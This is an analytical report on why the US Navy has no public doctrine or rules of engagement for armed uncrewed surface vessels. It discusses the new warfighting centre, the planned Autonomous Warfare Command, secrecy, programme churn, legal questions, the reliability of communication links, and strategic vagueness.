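In April, Caudle suggested a centre to develop training and tactics for robotic systems but gave no date (DefenseScoop, *Navy considers new Warfighting Development Center for robotic and autonomous systems*, 2026). The Navy created it on 24 September (Singsit, *US Navy forms RASWDC to expedite autonomous tech integration*, 2026). The centre is to write doctrine, tactics and procedures, and test systems in realistic settings. Its first commander, Rear Admiral Melvin Smith, said, "This is just day one" (ExecutiveGov, *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center*).

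Six days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command covering all the services. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up its own component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

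The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on what creating it requires. The National Law Review reports that the President can establish it under existing law, although its commander would need Senate confirmation and its special budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

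Vincent obtained a one-page memo of 30 November that sets these deadlines for the team planning the command:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's purchasing and other powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

None of these milestones concerns doctrine or ROE, and the mission Vincent quotes is mainly about building and sustaining unmanned systems quickly. The new command might later write its own concepts for using the systems, and the Navy's centre could then have to revise the doctrine from its first year during its second.

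### Six possible explanations

Neither the Senate testimony nor GAO's public summary explains why no firing rule for USVs is public, so any answer relies partly on inference. The explanation may also differ for doctrine and ROE, since the Navy could lack an agreed concept of operations while its commanders hold secret firing rules for particular missions.

### The rules exist but are secret

Secrecy is a good explanation for the missing ROE. The classified parts of the American standing rules could include a rule for USVs. The Navy has also withheld less sensitive facts. Breaking Defense reported that it would not let GAO disclose when a new USV was due to become operational. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* says the Navy did not reveal what the vessel sailing with the *Theodore Roosevelt* was carrying. The Navy is therefore unlikely to publish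 the distance at which a USV may open fire.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the missing doctrine. Caudle said in February that the Navy was in a "discovery phase" over how to organise command of its robotic forces, and Smith's centre began work on doctrine only in September. If the Navy had a complete secret doctrine, it would be odd for its senior officer to tell reporters that he was still working out the command structure, though both men could have known of classified rules for particular missions.

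### General rules are thought to be enough

No official quoted in these records has claimed that the general ROE are sufficient for USVs; that is an inference from U.S. actions. Central Command used armed Corsairs in July without any published USV rule, which suggests that its commanders found enough authority in existing rules or in the orders for that operation.

Gassler and Trinque told senators that the Navy would look after its unmanned force through "the same standard model" as the rest of the fleet, a cycle of maintenance, training, certification and deployment. This shows a preference for existing methods but doesn't cover the decision to fire.

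Other officials have stressed how different the vessels are. Miller said that working with fully autonomous ones requires a "completely different mindset". According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth said that the robotic revolution had "enormous implications" for doctrine, among other things. The Navy's decision to set up a centre for new doctrine also suggests that it thought the old doctrine was inadequate. However, the Navy can still use new tactics under old ROE, just as a new type of frigate does not normally need its own definition of hostile intent.

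This explanation is more convincing for strikes on chosen targets, such as the one at Bandar Abbas, than for patrols that may meet an unknown boat.

### Programmes keep changing

The record supports this explanation best for the larger vessels. The Navy asked companies for ideas for the Modular Attack Surface Craft in July 2025, and less than nine months later Gassler and Trinque told senators the Navy had cancelled the competition. Anyone who had started writing a concept of operations for that craft would have had to check whether it still applied. According to the budget papers, the Navy also meant to use lessons from prototypes to shape doctrine for the fleet. By skipping further government-funded prototypes, it gave up some trials that might have supplied those lessons.

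The offices in charge also changed. The Navy set up a purchasing office in December 2025 to bring together 47 programmes, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*. By August 2026 it had created the post of portfolio manager, with authority over requirements, budgets and fielding.

The missing concept may also have helped to delay the earlier programmes, which Congress limited partly because it had not seen how the Navy would use the vessels. Gassler and Trinque insisted that fleet concepts still drove the requirements after the change in purchasing. If so, the concepts survived the cancellation but have not been published.

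The small boats are the main evidence against this explanation. Squadron Three has operated the same type of GARC since 2024, which gave the Navy two years to write rules for it before the attack on the *Peleliu*. Many of these rules also do not depend on the hull. An officer can decide who may approve fire, and what a vessel must do when it loses its link, before knowing whether the vessel will be 16 or 180 feet long.

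### Legal questions are still open

Lawyers disagree over whether a vessel with nobody aboard can be a warship, and some of that disagreement has reached Congress. The Congressional Research Service cites Cheema and Sarandinaki, the two Navy lawyers who wrote about remote command, among those who have raised questions about concepts of operations for large USVs. Using contractors as operators would raise more legal questions.

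The only Navy remark in this record linking unfinished rules to lawyers is the phone operator's 2014 comment about the swarm boats. The Navy has since taken a public position on warship status, and the main legal limits on an attack do not depend on that status. GAO's summary attributes the delays it examined to leadership, organisation and purchasing methods. Law may have made some rules harder to draft, especially those for boarding and capture, but there is little evidence that it delayed doctrine as a whole.

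### Links and reliability are unproven

Congress evidently doubts that large USVs can run for long without repairs, or it would not have required the 30-day demonstration. Even a success would leave considerable doubt. If failures strike at random at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is

P = e^(−t/m),

where *m* is the average number of hours between failures. A vessel would have a 5% chance of passing the 720-hour test if

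m = 720 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 240 hours.

One successful test is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a vessel that breaks down every ten days on average. Caudle has warned about having to cross "5,000nmi of Pacific", Shephard Media reported. That takes about 333 hours at 15 knots, and such a vessel would have only a 25% chance of crossing without a breakdown. This breakdown rate is the worst that the test would allow at that confidence level, and a real vessel could be much more reliable.

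The required demonstration does not cover the communications link. A USV could complete 30 days on a test stand ashore without exchanging a message with an operator. Gassler and Trinque stated that crewed ships will assure control in the hardest conditions, which implies that the Navy expects enemies to interfere with its links. They did not describe what an armed USV should do if the crewed ship sinks or moves out of range.

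Doubts about reliability are a sensible reason to delay arming a vessel or sending it far from help, but a poor reason to delay writing the rules, because a lost-link rule sets out what the vessel should do when its link fails. The Navy could start with a strict rule, such as holding fire whenever contact is lost, and relax it if trials went well. Officials also told the Senate that the technology was mature enough to buy, so they cannot easily blame its immaturity for the lack of a rule.

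### Vagueness keeps options open

Caudle said he had specifically left some theatres and platforms out of the *Fighting Instructions* (Fabey, *West 2026*, 2026). Gassler and Trinque praised containers for preserving "decision space" and wrote that USVs would give opponents more dilemmas. An enemy who cannot tell whether a container holds missiles or food has to treat every vessel as a possible threat. The enemy's uncertainty about when a vessel will fire would add to that advantage.

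These officials were discussing what forces to build and where to use them. None said that the Navy was deliberately keeping its rules of engagement vague, so applying their reasoning to those rules is an inference. Caudle also called for more precision, at least inside the Navy, by asking for robotic systems to be "describable in standard terms, interfaces and outcomes" so that commanders know what to request.

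Vagueness has also caused problems. It gave Congress a reason to restrict the earlier programmes, and an opinion article in Breaking Defense criticised the *Fighting Instructions* for not specifying how much of each type of force the Navy needs. An unclear firing rule could also make a crisis more dangerous, because an opponent who does not know how close they can come before a vessel fires may come too close by accident.

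The Navy can write a precise rule and classify it, so it does not need a vague one to keep an enemy uncertain. If the rule is also vague to the Navy's own officers, the lieutenant in charge of a USV division has to guess what it allows.
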